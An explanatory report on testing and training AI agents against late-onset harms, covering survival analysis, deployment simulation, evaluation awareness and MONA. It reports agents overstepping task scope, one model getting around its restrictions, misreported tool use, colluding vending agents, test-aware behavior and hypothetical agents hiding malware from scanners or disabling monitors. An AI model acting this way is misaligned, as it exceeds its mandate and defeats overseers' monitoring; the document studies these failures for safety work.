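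Across 25,207 runs of 13 models, the models best at completing tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. At least one run succeeded without overstepping on 86% of the tasks the researchers analyzed, so overstepping was usually unnecessary. Agents tended to collect excess data 20–50% of the way through a run, and to expand the task or continue past its intended end 60–80% of the way through.

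That timing is only weak evidence of late-onset harm. Every run was a single session, and the researchers placed the temptations in the results of earlier, permitted steps, so the tasks' design partly determined when an agent could overstep. The tasks were also a stress test, so the rates are not estimates of how often agents overstep in ordinary use.

Vending-Bench (2025), from the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, tested agents on a much longer job, running a simulated vending-machine business. Its successor, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, covers a simulated year and many millions of tokens. The agent manages stock, prices, daily fees and suppliers, some of whom are dishonest. Each model's score is its average over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy could make about $63,000 in the year.

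In a competitive version, several models run rival vending machines and can email one another. Claude Opus 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Competition can lower everyone's profits, so this balance isn't directly comparable with the $63,000 estimate for an agent working alone.

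A low balance also doesn't show that an agent drifted. An agent that sets bad prices from the first day will end the year with little money even if its behavior never changes. Detecting drift would require comparing the agent's decisions early and late in the year under similar market conditions.

### How drift and rewarded habits combine

Drift can introduce an error that makes a rewarded habit harmful. Suppose training rewards an agent for trusting earlier work instead of checking it. This saves time in short tasks, where there is little earlier work to get wrong. In a long deployment, the same habit lets an old error affect all the later work that depends on it.

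In a hypothetical analysis, each question an agent answers has a 2% chance of introducing an error that makes every later answer wrong. Before its last answer, the agent can either trust its stored results or check and repair them. A correct last answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. Checking always works, but the extra steps lower the score by 0.05.

| Number of questions | Chance of an inherited error at the last question | Average score if the agent trusts earlier work | Average score if it checks |
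|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| 33 | 48% | 0.52 | 0.95 |

Training on three-question tasks would slightly favor trusting earlier work without checking it, although the same habit nearly halves the score on a task as long as those in LongDS-Bench. Longer tasks contain more earlier work that could be wrong. If checking had no downside, training would favor it even on the short tasks.

Agents often trust earlier work. They trusted pyflow's outdated instruction file, and one agent in SWE-Maintain reused a faulty method. Agents also took fewer steps late in LongDS-Bench tasks, which the same trust could explain. None of these studies tested whether training rewarded this trust, so that remains a hypothesis.

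Summaries could become harmful in a similar way. When training rewards an agent's summaries according to the final score, as in *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, it doesn't reward keeping a rule that never affects that score. When space is short, training could even favor dropping the rule to make room for details that help finish the task. Chen found an effect of space without any training. As the limit on a summary tightened from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and violations rose from 7% to 28%. If reward training had the same effect, losing the rule would be a late harm caused by a rewarded way of summarizing, rather than simply drift.

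A habit can also create the persistent state that later causes harm. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that its deployed agents regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, and none made a meaningful profit despite frequent help from staff. One agent sold credits at its happy-hour price, in effect borrowing from customers on terrible terms. Such a sale pleases the customer immediately, but the business still owes the goods later. Training on people's ratings may have encouraged this eagerness to please, as it can encourage flattery in chatbots, but the agents' behavior after training can't confirm that.

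When drift and a habit together cause a failure, removing only one of them may be misleading about the cause. Correcting the old error stops the immediate harm, which could make drift look like the only cause, but an agent that still trusts earlier work will spread the next error too. Making the agent check its work could prevent both failures, even though its trust in earlier work created neither error.

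## Tests that can detect late-onset failures

Short tests can miss a late failure however often a developer repeats them. Suppose that system A has a 0.1% chance of failing at every step. System B cannot fail in its first 500 steps, but after that it has a 0.2% chance of failing at each step. These chances are hazard rates. If hₜ is the hazard rate at step t, the chance of reaching step k without a failure is:

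survival to step k = (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − hₖ)

Over 1,000 steps this gives 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ for A and 0.998⁵⁰⁰ for B, which are both about 0.37. Roughly 63% of runs have failed by then in either system, but shorter runs give very different results:

| Length of run | Runs of A that fail | Runs of B that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 9.5% | 0% |
| 500 steps | 39.4% | 0% |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 63% |
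| 2,000 steps | 86% | 95% |

Ten 100-step runs of A are as likely to include a failure as one 1,000-step run. A million 100-step runs of B would include no failures, but three 1,000-step runs of B would include at least one about 95% of the time.

### Why the hazard rate changes

An agent's hazard rate can depend on what has already happened in the run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, in which 90.5% of edits by GPT-4 eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard tasks cause more failed edits, so part of this difference may come from the tasks rather than the earlier errors.

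The paper also models how errors build up. Suppose each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and a run that contains an error has a 5% chance of failing at each later step. If the agent never corrects errors, the hazard rate climbs from zero to about 1.1% after 10 steps and 2.5% after 50, because more of the surviving runs contain an error. 11% of runs survive 100 steps, compared with 77% if the agent has a 50% chance of correcting an error at each step. A rising hazard rate can therefore come from uncorrected mistakes alone, so it does not show that training rewarded a harmful habit.

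The average hazard rate can also fall while the risk in individual projects rises. Suppose half of a company's projects are fragile and have a 1% chance of failing at each step, while the others have a 0.1% chance. The average starts at 0.55% and falls to about 0.11% by step 500, even though no project has become safer, because nearly all the fragile projects have failed by then. The average would still have fallen if the risk in the sturdier projects had doubled over the same period.

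### Runs that end before a failure

Many test runs stop before anything goes wrong, often because the budget runs out. Statisticians call these runs censored. *Towards end-to-end LLM-based censoring-aware survival analysis* (2026) explains that censoring in medical studies typically happens when a patient withdraws or the study ends before the event of interest. In both settings, the exact time of the event is unknown, but it had not happened by the time observation stopped.

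Suppose a developer starts ten runs. One fails at step 200, four stop at step 500 for lack of money, two fail at steps 700 and 900, and three reach step 1,000. Counting the four stopped runs as successes gives a survival rate of 70%, and leaving them out gives 50%. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard way to draw a survival curve, uses each run for as long as the developer observed it. Nine of ten runs survived step 200, four of the five still running survived step 700, and three of four survived step 900:

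9/10 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 54%

The method assumes that the decision to stop a run does not depend on how close the run was to failing. If engineers stop the runs that seem likely to fail, the curve will overstate the agent's safety.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies survival curves to agents in runs of up to 20 steps. The event it times is an agent's first "claim", a move that ends the run, and not a harm. The paper also fits a model of the hazard rate h at each step:

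log(h / (1 − h)) = αₜ + effects of the AI model and the test condition

The term αₜ has a separate value for each step, so the hazard rate can rise or fall over the run. To look for late-onset harm, a researcher could check whether αₜ rises at steps beyond the length of the training episodes. The formula gives each AI model a constant effect, which would spread a late difference across the whole run. To compare a model before and after reward training, the researcher would have to let that effect vary with time.

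### The limits of a clean record

If a system fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. After 300 runs without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the system fails in no more than about 1% of such runs.

The bound applies only to runs as long as the ones tested, on similar tasks. System B would pass 300 runs of 100 steps, and the 1% bound would be correct for that length, yet B fails in most runs of 1,000 steps. Dividing the bound by 100 to get a risk per step, then multiplying by 1,000, assumes a constant hazard rate, which a test for late-onset harm needs to check.

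### Full-length runs and aged starting points

The most direct test runs the agent for as long as its deployment will last. It requires few assumptions but a lot of time and money. To detect a failure that occurs in 5% of full-length runs with 95% confidence, a developer needs 59 runs. The developer may also replace the model before a three-month test ends. Even a full-length run can miss harm that appears after it stops, such as an outage caused by an update the agent skipped in its final week.

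Full-length runs are easier to interpret if the test does not get harder over time. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) introduces AgingBench, which tracks an agent's performance on the same knowledge over many sessions. A fall in that score is better evidence of decline than a fall on questions that depend on more and more earlier work. But repeating a question could remind the agent of what it would otherwise forget, so in some runs the agent should get the question only once, near the end.

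Another design uses fewer resources by starting the agent late in the process. The developer prepares an old code base, a long conversation or a full set of notes, saves a copy, and gives the agent short tasks that start from that copy. In the example of system B, 100-step runs that begin at step 500 would fail 18% of the time. Preparing the saved copy takes the most work, but it can be reused for hundreds of short tests.

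The saved copy must contain whatever makes the later failures possible. If a developer writes the old notes by hand, or takes the code from a different model's deployment, the copy may lack the faults the new agent would have introduced. Having the agent produce the copy through its own work avoids this problem, but requires at least some long runs.

### The same task with different histories

When an agent fails in an old project, the cause might be its own earlier code or the difficulty of the task. SWE-Maintain separated these possibilities by giving agents the same coding task in their own earlier code and in the developers' code. *PAST-Bench* (2026) uses the same kind of pairing to test memory. An agent attempts a task in a fresh session, once with and once without access to what earlier episodes left behind, such as notes, saved files and profile entries. Both runs use the same prompt,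 grading, tools and random seed. Control episodes check whether a gain could have come from a shortcut in the prompt or from outdated information.

The drawbacks are that each pair needs two runs and detects only the effects of whatever differs between them. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compares whole sequences of tasks. Two copies of an agent start in identical environments and receive the same tasks at the same points. One copy keeps its memory, saved skills and searchable history, while the other has them cleared by the software after every task. Changes to the environment persist for both copies, so the two environments can diverge as the agents act differently. If both copies neglect upkeep equally, both environments deteriorate and the comparison shows no difference.

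Whether a test detects late failures also depends on how it measures success. One measure in the same paper records when an agent first finishes updating its saved knowledge after a change, but not whether that knowledge stays correct, so an agent could score well and lose the update a week later.

A real difference between paired runs may still need more analysis. In machine-learning experiments by Qin and colleagues, experience sped up all five agents. But after the researchers matched the number of solutions each agent tried and excluded the time before its first valid one, experience clearly helped only Claude Sonnet 4.6. That advantage also disappeared when they subtracted the score of each run's first solution, so experience mainly helped agents find a first solution sooner or start with a better one.

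*PATH-Bench* (2026) varies what the history contains rather than whether there is one. It repeats the same test task along two sequences of earlier tasks, one mostly helpful and the other mostly harmful to performance on that task. Scores eroded along the sequences on two sets of tasks, though on one of them, WildToolBench, they stayed within about five percentage points of their starting level through all 12 repetitions, and three agents did about as well or better after the mostly harmful history. Results from one kind of work may therefore be a poor guide to results from another.

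### Finding the cause with resets

Once an agent starts to fail, engineers can look for the cause by changing parts of its persistent state separately and together. They might clear its notes, repair its code, do both, or do neither, and then give each version the same tasks. If repairing the code restores performance but clearing the notes doesn't, the cause is probably in the code. If performance recovers only when they do both, each part may be causing failures by itself.

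*Your Agents Are Aging Too* makes finer distinctions among memory failures. A fact might be missing because a summary dropped it, hard to retrieve because the notes contain many similar facts, or outdated because a later fact replaced it. Its benchmark records how facts relate across sessions so that the scoring can tell these failures apart. It can also introduce maintenance events at chosen sessions to test whether maintenance causes damage.

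Resets are fairly easy if the software saves copies as it runs. But a reset can discard useful work, as Xu and colleagues found with LongDS-Bench. It also doesn't remove a habit of neglecting upkeep, so the test has to continue afterward.

### Compressed time and accelerated life testing

Engineers have long tested products that must last longer than any practical test. In accelerated life testing, they run a component under extra stress, such as heat, and use a model of the failure process to estimate its life in normal use. For many electronic faults, the speed-up from heat is:

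acceleration factor = exp[(E/k) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

Here T₁ and T₂ are the normal and test temperatures in kelvin, E is the energy needed to trigger the fault, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, raising the temperature from 55°C to 125°C speeds up the fault about 78 times, so 1,000 hours of testing are equivalent to almost nine years of use. The calculation works only if the heat speeds up the same fault that would occur in normal use and isn't high enough to cause a different one, such as a melted part.

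AI developers can similarly save time by removing the waits between tasks. The vending-machine benchmark described earlier simulates a year of operation in less than a year. In a software test, the developer can give an agent three months of tickets one after another and advance the computer's clock between them. This works well for damage that depends on the number of tasks, such as duplicated code. For damage that depends on the passage of time, the simulation must also include events that would occur over those months, such as new versions of outside components, expiring security certificates, and customers leaving after months of poor service.

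A developer can also add stress, for instance by giving an agent a smaller context window so that compaction happens more often and a lost instruction shows up sooner. But no one has established an equivalent of the temperature formula for AI agents. Ten compactions in a day may not do the same damage as ten over a month, because an agent that works for a month also collects new notes and receives corrections from people. Stress tests can therefore reveal a kind of failure, but they are a poor basis for estimating when it will happen.

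*Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes using survival methods from medicine and industrial engineering to forecast how long an agent will work reliably. The forecasts would use signs such as slower responses or less consistent answers. The paper's survival curves are hypotheses rather than measurements, and an agent that neglects upkeep could answer quickly and consistently until the neglect causes an outage.

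### Delayed audits and staged release

Some outcomes can't be simulated well, so a developer can use a delayed audit to check the real ones. The developer picks finished tasks at random and examines their results after, say, 30, 90 and 180 days. In the shopping study by Liang and colleagues, people gave a second rating after they learned what they had bought, which revealed harm that their first rating had missed.

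Waiting to see how an agent's work turns out takes little effort, but it delays the answer, and a later outcome may have many causes. An outage could result from the agent's work, a colleague's change or a supplier's mistake. Auditors therefore need a comparison group, such as similar projects that people maintain. They should also treat recent tasks as censored, because a task finished last month has had only one month to go wrong.

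Staged release begins with a few users or low-risk projects and adds more if the results are good. OpenAI did this with the long-running model described earlier, which in one case took an hour to find a way around its restrictions. Real users bear some of the harm, however. A staged release can also move too fast. If each stage lasts two weeks, a problem that takes three months to develop will reach everyone before anybody sees it.

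Drug regulators face the same problem. Trials before approval usually include too few patients, for too short a time, to reveal every rare or delayed side effect, so regulators keep collecting reports from doctors and patients after approval and may require companies to run further studies. Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its US approval, when a long trial found more heart attacks and strokes among people taking it than among those on a placebo. The researchers initially reported that the extra risk appeared only after 18 months, but the journal that published the trial later retracted that statement because a corrected analysis did not support it. A trial large enough to show that a drug causes harm can still be too small to show when the harm begins, and this is probably true of trials of AI agents too.

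Drug regulators have one advantage, because a pill's formula stays the same for years. AI companies often replace a model within months, so the version that caused a late failure may already be out of use by the time auditors find the failure.

### Simulating a deployment before release

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), from December, divides the company's methods into fixed tests of known risks, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits that search for failures. It also covers deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in detail:

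1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with a released model, each cut off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Use a fixed grading method to estimate how often each kind will occur.
5. If the company releases the model, grade real conversations in the same way and compare the rates with the estimates.

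OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior. The simulation's typical estimate of a misbehavior's rate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

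For GPT-5.4, the simulation was about as accurate overall as assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, partly because many rates had barely changed. The simulation's worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The estimate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behaved.

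The company had another AI model imitate the agents' tools. When this model had access to the original files and a record of earlier tool responses, a second model could hardly tell simulated work from real work.

Deployment simulation in effect tests a model from an aged starting point, since the earlier conversation may be long. But the older model produced that history, and the new model adds only one reply. The method can therefore show that a new model ignores an instruction from 50 messages earlier, but not what happens after that model has skipped upkeep for 50 tickets. Preliminary experiments in which the new model wrote several replies did not improve the estimates, but those estimates concerned misbehavior that a grader could recognize in a single reply. The method also can't be expected to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

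### Models that recognize a test

A test is misleading if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. Deployment simulation gives the model few clues that it is being tested. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with nearly all examples from some traditional evaluations.

Models don't always behave better when they recognize a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in long tasks where an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six behaved worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its results substantially, and misstating the test's purpose made them substantially worse.

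This distinction may explain the results of an informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. That sentence told the model both that it was being tested and what the test was for. With the same sentence added, the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative, and it comes from one environment.

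Developers can also look inside a model for signs of test awareness. In Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts contained internal evidence that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company did not report how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. Without that information, the 43% figure is a reason to trust the audits less, but no one can use it to correct their results.

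A test for neglected upkeep can fail by drawing attention to the upkeep. An agent that receives a ticket titled "maintenance check" may update every component, even if it would have skipped them all during ordinary work. A better test gives the agent normal tickets that don't mention upkeep, then checks afterwards whether the agent did it. Another weakness of long simulations is that they give the agent more time to notice that the customers are scripted or that no real person ever replies.

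### Reading very long transcripts

A three-month run can produce far more text than anyone can read. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that turns an agent's transcript into a timeline. Ordinary software extracts facts from the transcript, such as when compaction occurred, when a person sent a message and how many tokens the agent used. AI models then label what the agent was doing at each turn, using categories the evaluators chose beforehand. A reviewer can click from any label to the original text.

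The researchers tried it on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to write a machine-learning paper. The run included 8 compactions and generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from 79 helper agents that the main agent delegated work to. The judges labeled only 2 of the main agent's 580 outputs as forming a hypothesis. The agent may have had few ideas, or the judges may have missed ideas in outputs they labeled as something else.

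The researchers measured consistency by having the same judge label every output five times. It gave the same label all five times for about 82% of outputs. They did not compare its labels with those of human experts, so even consistent labels could still be wrong.

A timeline like this could help evaluators find when a late failure began. They could check whether an agent runs fewer tests as the weeks pass, or changes its behavior after a compaction. In the example, a new phase of work began within ten steps of 4 of the 8 compactions. Pilditch and colleagues caution that the agent might have changed direction at those points anyway. Evaluators would need repeated runs with and without compaction to find out, because Transect can't determine this from a single run.

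The finished work also needs checking, separately from the transcript. The researchers looked up the 46 references in the agent's paper in three public databases and could not confirm 18 of them, compared with 4 of 69 in a human-written paper on the same question. That doesn't prove that the agent invented any references, but activity labels alone would not reveal the problem.

### Long tasks are not long deployments

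Measures of what AI can do don't necessarily show how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, and tracks the difficulty of tasks that models can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated these measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

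The open-ended tasks are harder to score than code and mathematics, where automatic checks work well, because success can be poorly defined or slow to confirm. In one such task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. Late-onset harm is also hard to measure because it may not appear for months.

METR's measure is also based on how long a task takes a person, not how long a model has been deployed. A model might finish a job in an hour that takes a person two weeks. That would show great ability, but outdated notes or neglected updates would have had only an hour to accumulate. Success on the job therefore wouldn't establish that a company could leave the model unattended for two weeks.

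### A test plan for three months of work

Suppose the company with the ticket assistant wants to use it on 40 software projects for three months. Each project gets 20 tickets per working day, or about 1,300 in total. The company first defines a failure as either an outage that engineers trace to the assistant's work or a component with a known security flaw where an available update goes uninstalled for more than 14 days. The second measure can reveal neglect well before an outage.

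The company begins by testing 300 single tickets in fresh copies of its projects. If none causes a failure, the chance of failure on such a ticket is probably below 1%. That is a weak result for a three-month job of 1,300 tickets, because a constant risk of 1% per ticket would make a failure almost certain. To limit a constant risk to 5% over the full job, the company would need about 76,000 single-ticket tests without a failure. Completing 59 full-length runs without a failure would give the same assurance, since they contain about as many tickets, and would also catch a risk that rises with time.

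The company can do 20 full-length runs. If a ticket takes the assistant ten minutes, a simulated quarter takes about nine days, and the runs can happen in parallel. The company replays real tickets from the previous year, none of which mention upkeep, and releases each new version of an outside component at the correct point in the sequence. If all 20 runs were clean, the upper bound on the chance of failure in a simulated quarter would still be about 14%, so this stage can rule out only a fairly common problem.

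The software saves each project at the end of every simulated month. Engineers then make a second copy of each final version and install all the overdue updates. Fresh sessions of the assistant attempt the same 50 tickets in both copies, with and without the notes from the earlier work. Imagine that the success rates are:

| | Notes kept | Notes cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Code as the assistant left it | 61% | 62% |
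| Code with overdue updates installed | 83% | 84% |

Clearing the notes makes almost no difference, while repairing the code raises success by 22 points. The company would conclude that neglected upkeep was causing most of the avoidable failures. It should then let the assistant continue in the repaired projects to see whether it neglects the next updates too. These results don't show whether training rewarded the neglect, but the model's developer could investigate by repeating the runs with versions of the model from before and after reward training.

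If the company fixes the problem and the new runs go well, it can begin a staged release. The assistant starts on 10 low-risk projects, takes on 10 more after 30 days and the remaining 20 after 60. Engineers keep a few similar projects for comparison and do the upkeep there themselves. If no project has failed after 90 days, the evidence is still much stronger for young deployments than for old ones:

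| Age of deployment | Projects that have reached it | Upper bound on the chance of failure by that age |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 40 | 7% |
| 60 days | 20 | 14% |
| 90 days | 10 | 26% |

These bounds assume that the projects fail independently. If all 40 rely on the same component, one bad update could break them together, and 40 projects would provide little more evidence than one.

If a serious failure occurs, the company pauses the assistant everywhere and checks the other projects for the same cause before resuming. Audits continue for three months after the assistant's last ticket, because an update it skipped in the final week might not cause an outage until much later. If the model's developer replaces the model partway through, the company has to start counting again for the new version, but the new version takes over projects that are just as old and still lack every update the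 old one skipped.

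## Training so that late costs count

A test can reveal that the ticket assistant neglects upkeep, but the developer has to change the training to stop this. The developer can lengthen the training episodes, train on sequences of tasks, score the state the agent leaves its work in, or retrain the model after a failure. Longer episodes and task sequences carry a risk, because they can also teach an agent to plan further ahead.

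### Longer episodes and credit assignment

The simplest change is to let each episode run until the harm appears. In the earlier shortcut example, training discouraged the shortcut when the cut-off came any time after step 55. But a longer episode contains more actions, which makes it harder to identify which of them caused the result. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

GRPO, the algorithm mentioned earlier, handles it crudely by giving every action in an attempt the same adjustment, which depends on how far the attempt's score is from the average of all the attempts at that task. Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a 100-turn job and two succeed. The average is 0.5, so in the simplest version GRPO encourages every action in the two successes by 0.5 and discourages every action in the two failures by 0.5. If the agent skipped an update in both failures and one success,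 the net adjustment to skipping is −0.5. Any harmless action that occurred in the same three attempts gets the same penalty.

Such coincidences average out over many attempts, but the number of attempts needed rises steeply as an action's effect gets smaller. If about half of all attempts succeed, a statistician would need roughly 400 attempts with the action and 400 without it to have a good chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point effect on the success rate. Detecting a 1-point effect would need about 40,000 attempts of each kind.

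Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment in language models. Agents' episodes run from about 10 turns to more than 100. Zhang estimates that when a 100-turn episode is scored as a success or failure, the signal-to-noise ratio for each action is roughly 100 times worse than for a single-turn answer. With such a noisy signal, agents can fall into repetitive behavior.

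Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Actions*, found that GRPO was stable in short interactions but that its reward often collapsed suddenly in longer ones. They trace part of the problem to GRPO's use of the same average for comparison throughout a job, even though the chance of success changes. For example, an agent that has just found the right document is much more likely to succeed than it was at the start. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to estimate the chance of success at each point. PPO was more stable than GRPO but learned more slowly, because the second model has to learn first.

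The researchers' own method scores each action separately. It represents actions by their meaning, so two wordings of the same search count as similar, and it favors actions that resemble those in successful attempts. A small model trained with this method to answer questions by searching averaged about 44% accuracy across seven question sets, compared with 39.5% for GRPO and 40.5% for PPO. The extra calculations added less than 1% to training time.

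Better credit assignment helps a model learn from a long episode, but it doesn't account for harm that happens after the episode ends. If an attempt is counted as successful before the outage happens, and successful attempts typically skip upkeep, better credit assignment could more quickly teach the model to neglect upkeep.

A transcript may also lack the information needed to assign credit. Zhang proves that when an unrecorded factor affects the outcome, it may be impossible to tell from the text, actions and results even whether an action helped or hurt. A developer can test this more directly by saving a copy of the project just before the action, then continuing it both with and without the update. But both runs have to last long enough to reach the time of the outage. Long runs also take a lot of computation, since a 200-step episode takes about as many steps as four 50-step episodes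 and may produce only one score.

### Sequences of tasks without resets

A developer can also have the agent do several tasks in a row in the same environment, so that its files, notes and mistakes carry over. Romain Froger and colleagues test this approach in *No Reset*, which Voss (2026) describes in *Persistent Agents Need Sequential RL to Perform*. They built sequential versions of two benchmarks, GAIA2 for general assistants and SWE-Bench Pro for coding. Agents that did well on single tasks became noticeably less reliable as history and errors accumulated.

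The researchers then used reinforcement learning on whole sequences, so that agents could learn how their earlier actions limit what they can do later. This made the agents more reliable, and the improvement carried over to other kinds of task without further training. Voss gives no figures for the fall in reliability or the recovery, so it isn't clear how much of the fall the training reversed.

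Other tests suggest that the loss can be large. *SWE-Residual* (2026) tested five agents on work that other agents had left behind. Their success rates were lower than from a clean start, by 21 to 54 percentage points on DeepSWE and by 21 to 35 points on Terminal-Bench. The agents' ranking on DeepSWE also changed, so the agent that does best from a clean start may not be the best one to take over an old project. *HandsOffBench* (Chua, 2026) compared agents' performance on the same subtasks in isolation and within complete everyday projects, such as those that require work across several web applications. Agents did substantially worse within the projects, and none completed a whole project.

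Those benchmarks test finished agents. *CRONOS* (2026) compares two ways of training, using models that control robots. The models had to do four tasks in a row without a reset. Those that had trained with fewer resets did about as well on the first task as those that had trained with frequent ones, but better on the rest:

| Robot model | Success on second task, frequent resets in training | Success on second task, fewer resets in training |
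|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 26% | 40% |
| SpatialVLA | 18% | 33% |

By the fourth task, training with fewer resets had nearly doubled OpenVLA's success rate and nearly tripled SpatialVLA's. The pattern was similar for sequences the models had not seen in training.

These results don't show whether the robots learned to work in a disordered scene or to leave less disorder behind. Only the second would prevent late-onset harm. Suppose the ticket assistant trains on 50 tickets in a row, but the result of each ticket affects only the reward for actions taken on that ticket. The assistant could become very good at working in neglected code without any incentive to stop neglecting it. Training can discourage the assistant from skipping an update on ticket 3 only if a resulting failure on ticket 50 lowers the reward for skipping it.

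Training in an endless environment does not guarantee that late costs count. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) reviews experiments in simulated worlds that never reset and notes that these experiments don't isolate long-range credit assignment. A framework by Yanxi Chen and colleagues (2026) addresses the problem more directly. It trains a language model on long sequences in which it alternates between solving a task and updating its notes about the environment, to improve its performance on later tasks.

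Resets also have advantages. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) reports that random resets speed up learning in small simulated tasks without changing the behavior the agent finally learns, whereas discounting can change it. The random endings discussed earlier did reduce the weight of late harm. The difference is presumably that the agent's estimates of future reward can continue across a reset. Robots that train without resets can also explore poorly and learn much more slowly, so mixing long and short episodes may work better than removing every reset. In the earlier arithmetic, training discouraged the shortcut even when only one episode in ten was long enough to include the harm.

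### Scoring the state left behind

An episode can stay short if its score covers the final state of the environment as well as the task. The penalty for leaving a bad state only has to exceed the gain from the behavior, not equal the full later harm. In the shortcut example, the later harm totals 30, but any penalty above 1 would be enough.

For coding agents, the easiest check is whether the tests for earlier work still pass. Mehta and colleagues used a rule of this kind, which reduced the score to 0 if the agent broke an existing test. This rule should prevent many of the inherited failures in SWE-Maintain, since tests could already detect them when the next task began. It would not catch the ticket assistant's skipped updates, because the old tests pass whether or not the assistant installs them. To catch those, the developer would have to know that overdue updates matter and add a check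 for them.

Follow-up tasks can reveal problems that nobody has written a check for. The developer could save the agent's code at the end of an episode, have another agent attempt ten more tasks on it, and add the success rate to the first agent's score. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) has a suitable structure, although it is a test rather than a training method. It contains 69 software projects in which each step starts from the code the agent produced in earlier steps.

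Follow-up tasks make training slower and the score noisier. If each takes as long as the original task, adding ten of them means eleven times as much work. If agents succeed about half the time, the success rate measured over ten independent tasks would typically be off by about 16 percentage points by chance. Pan and colleagues found an average drop of 5.6 points when agents built on their own code, so training would need many attempts to learn from a difference that small.

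The same method can reward an agent for keeping useful notes. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) describes a training environment in which an agent makes purchases for a customer over six sessions. The software clears the conversation between sessions, so later purchases depend on what the agent has saved in its files. If the agent fails to record that the customer wants everything in black, it may buy the wrong item three sessions later. If training assigns credit across sessions, that mistake can lower the reward for leaving out the note.

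An agent may also learn to pass a check without achieving its purpose. A penalty for outdated components could lead the ticket assistant to install every new version without confirming that the billing service still works. Adding a check that the service works would help, but each check covers only what someone thought to include.

### Retraining after a failure

Developers can also wait for a failure in deployment and then change the reward to discourage the behavior. *MONA* calls this "patching" and describes it as the way developers currently deal with most reward hacking. Patching extends the training horizon, since a late consequence then affects the weights, but only after someone has been harmed.

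Suppose a developer releases the ticket assistant in January and a new version every three months. If neglected upkeep takes six months to cause an outage, the first outage comes in July. By then, the April version will be in use and may have the same habit. Even if the developer then corrected the habit completely, thousands of projects would still have overdue updates, each of which could cause another outage.

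Patching also requires the developer to notice the failure and connect it to the right behavior. If the new reward penalizes only a sign of the failure, the agent may learn to hide the sign. The researchers give the hypothetical example of an agent that is being trained to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. If further training penalizes only the malicious code that a scanner catches, the agent could learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. They compare this training to a weak antibiotic, which can leave resistant bacteria alive. Similarly, penalizing the ticket assistant for warnings about old components might teach it to turn off the warnings.

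### How MONA limits long-range planning

Longer episodes let training account for late harm, but they also let it reward plans that take many steps. An agent could usefully learn to install an update now to avoid an outage next month, but it could also learn to disable a monitor now so that it can earn an undeserved reward next month. Researchers at Google DeepMind designed MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) to prevent plans like disabling the monitor.

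In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it. MONA counts only the immediate reward and adds an approval score from an overseer, which can be a person or another AI system:

- Ordinary training: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …
- MONA: r₀ + approval

The approval score is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the job, and it should not depend on what happens later. An agent can therefore learn the first step of a long plan if the overseer understands why that step is useful. It gains nothing in training from a step that only prepares for a later trick.

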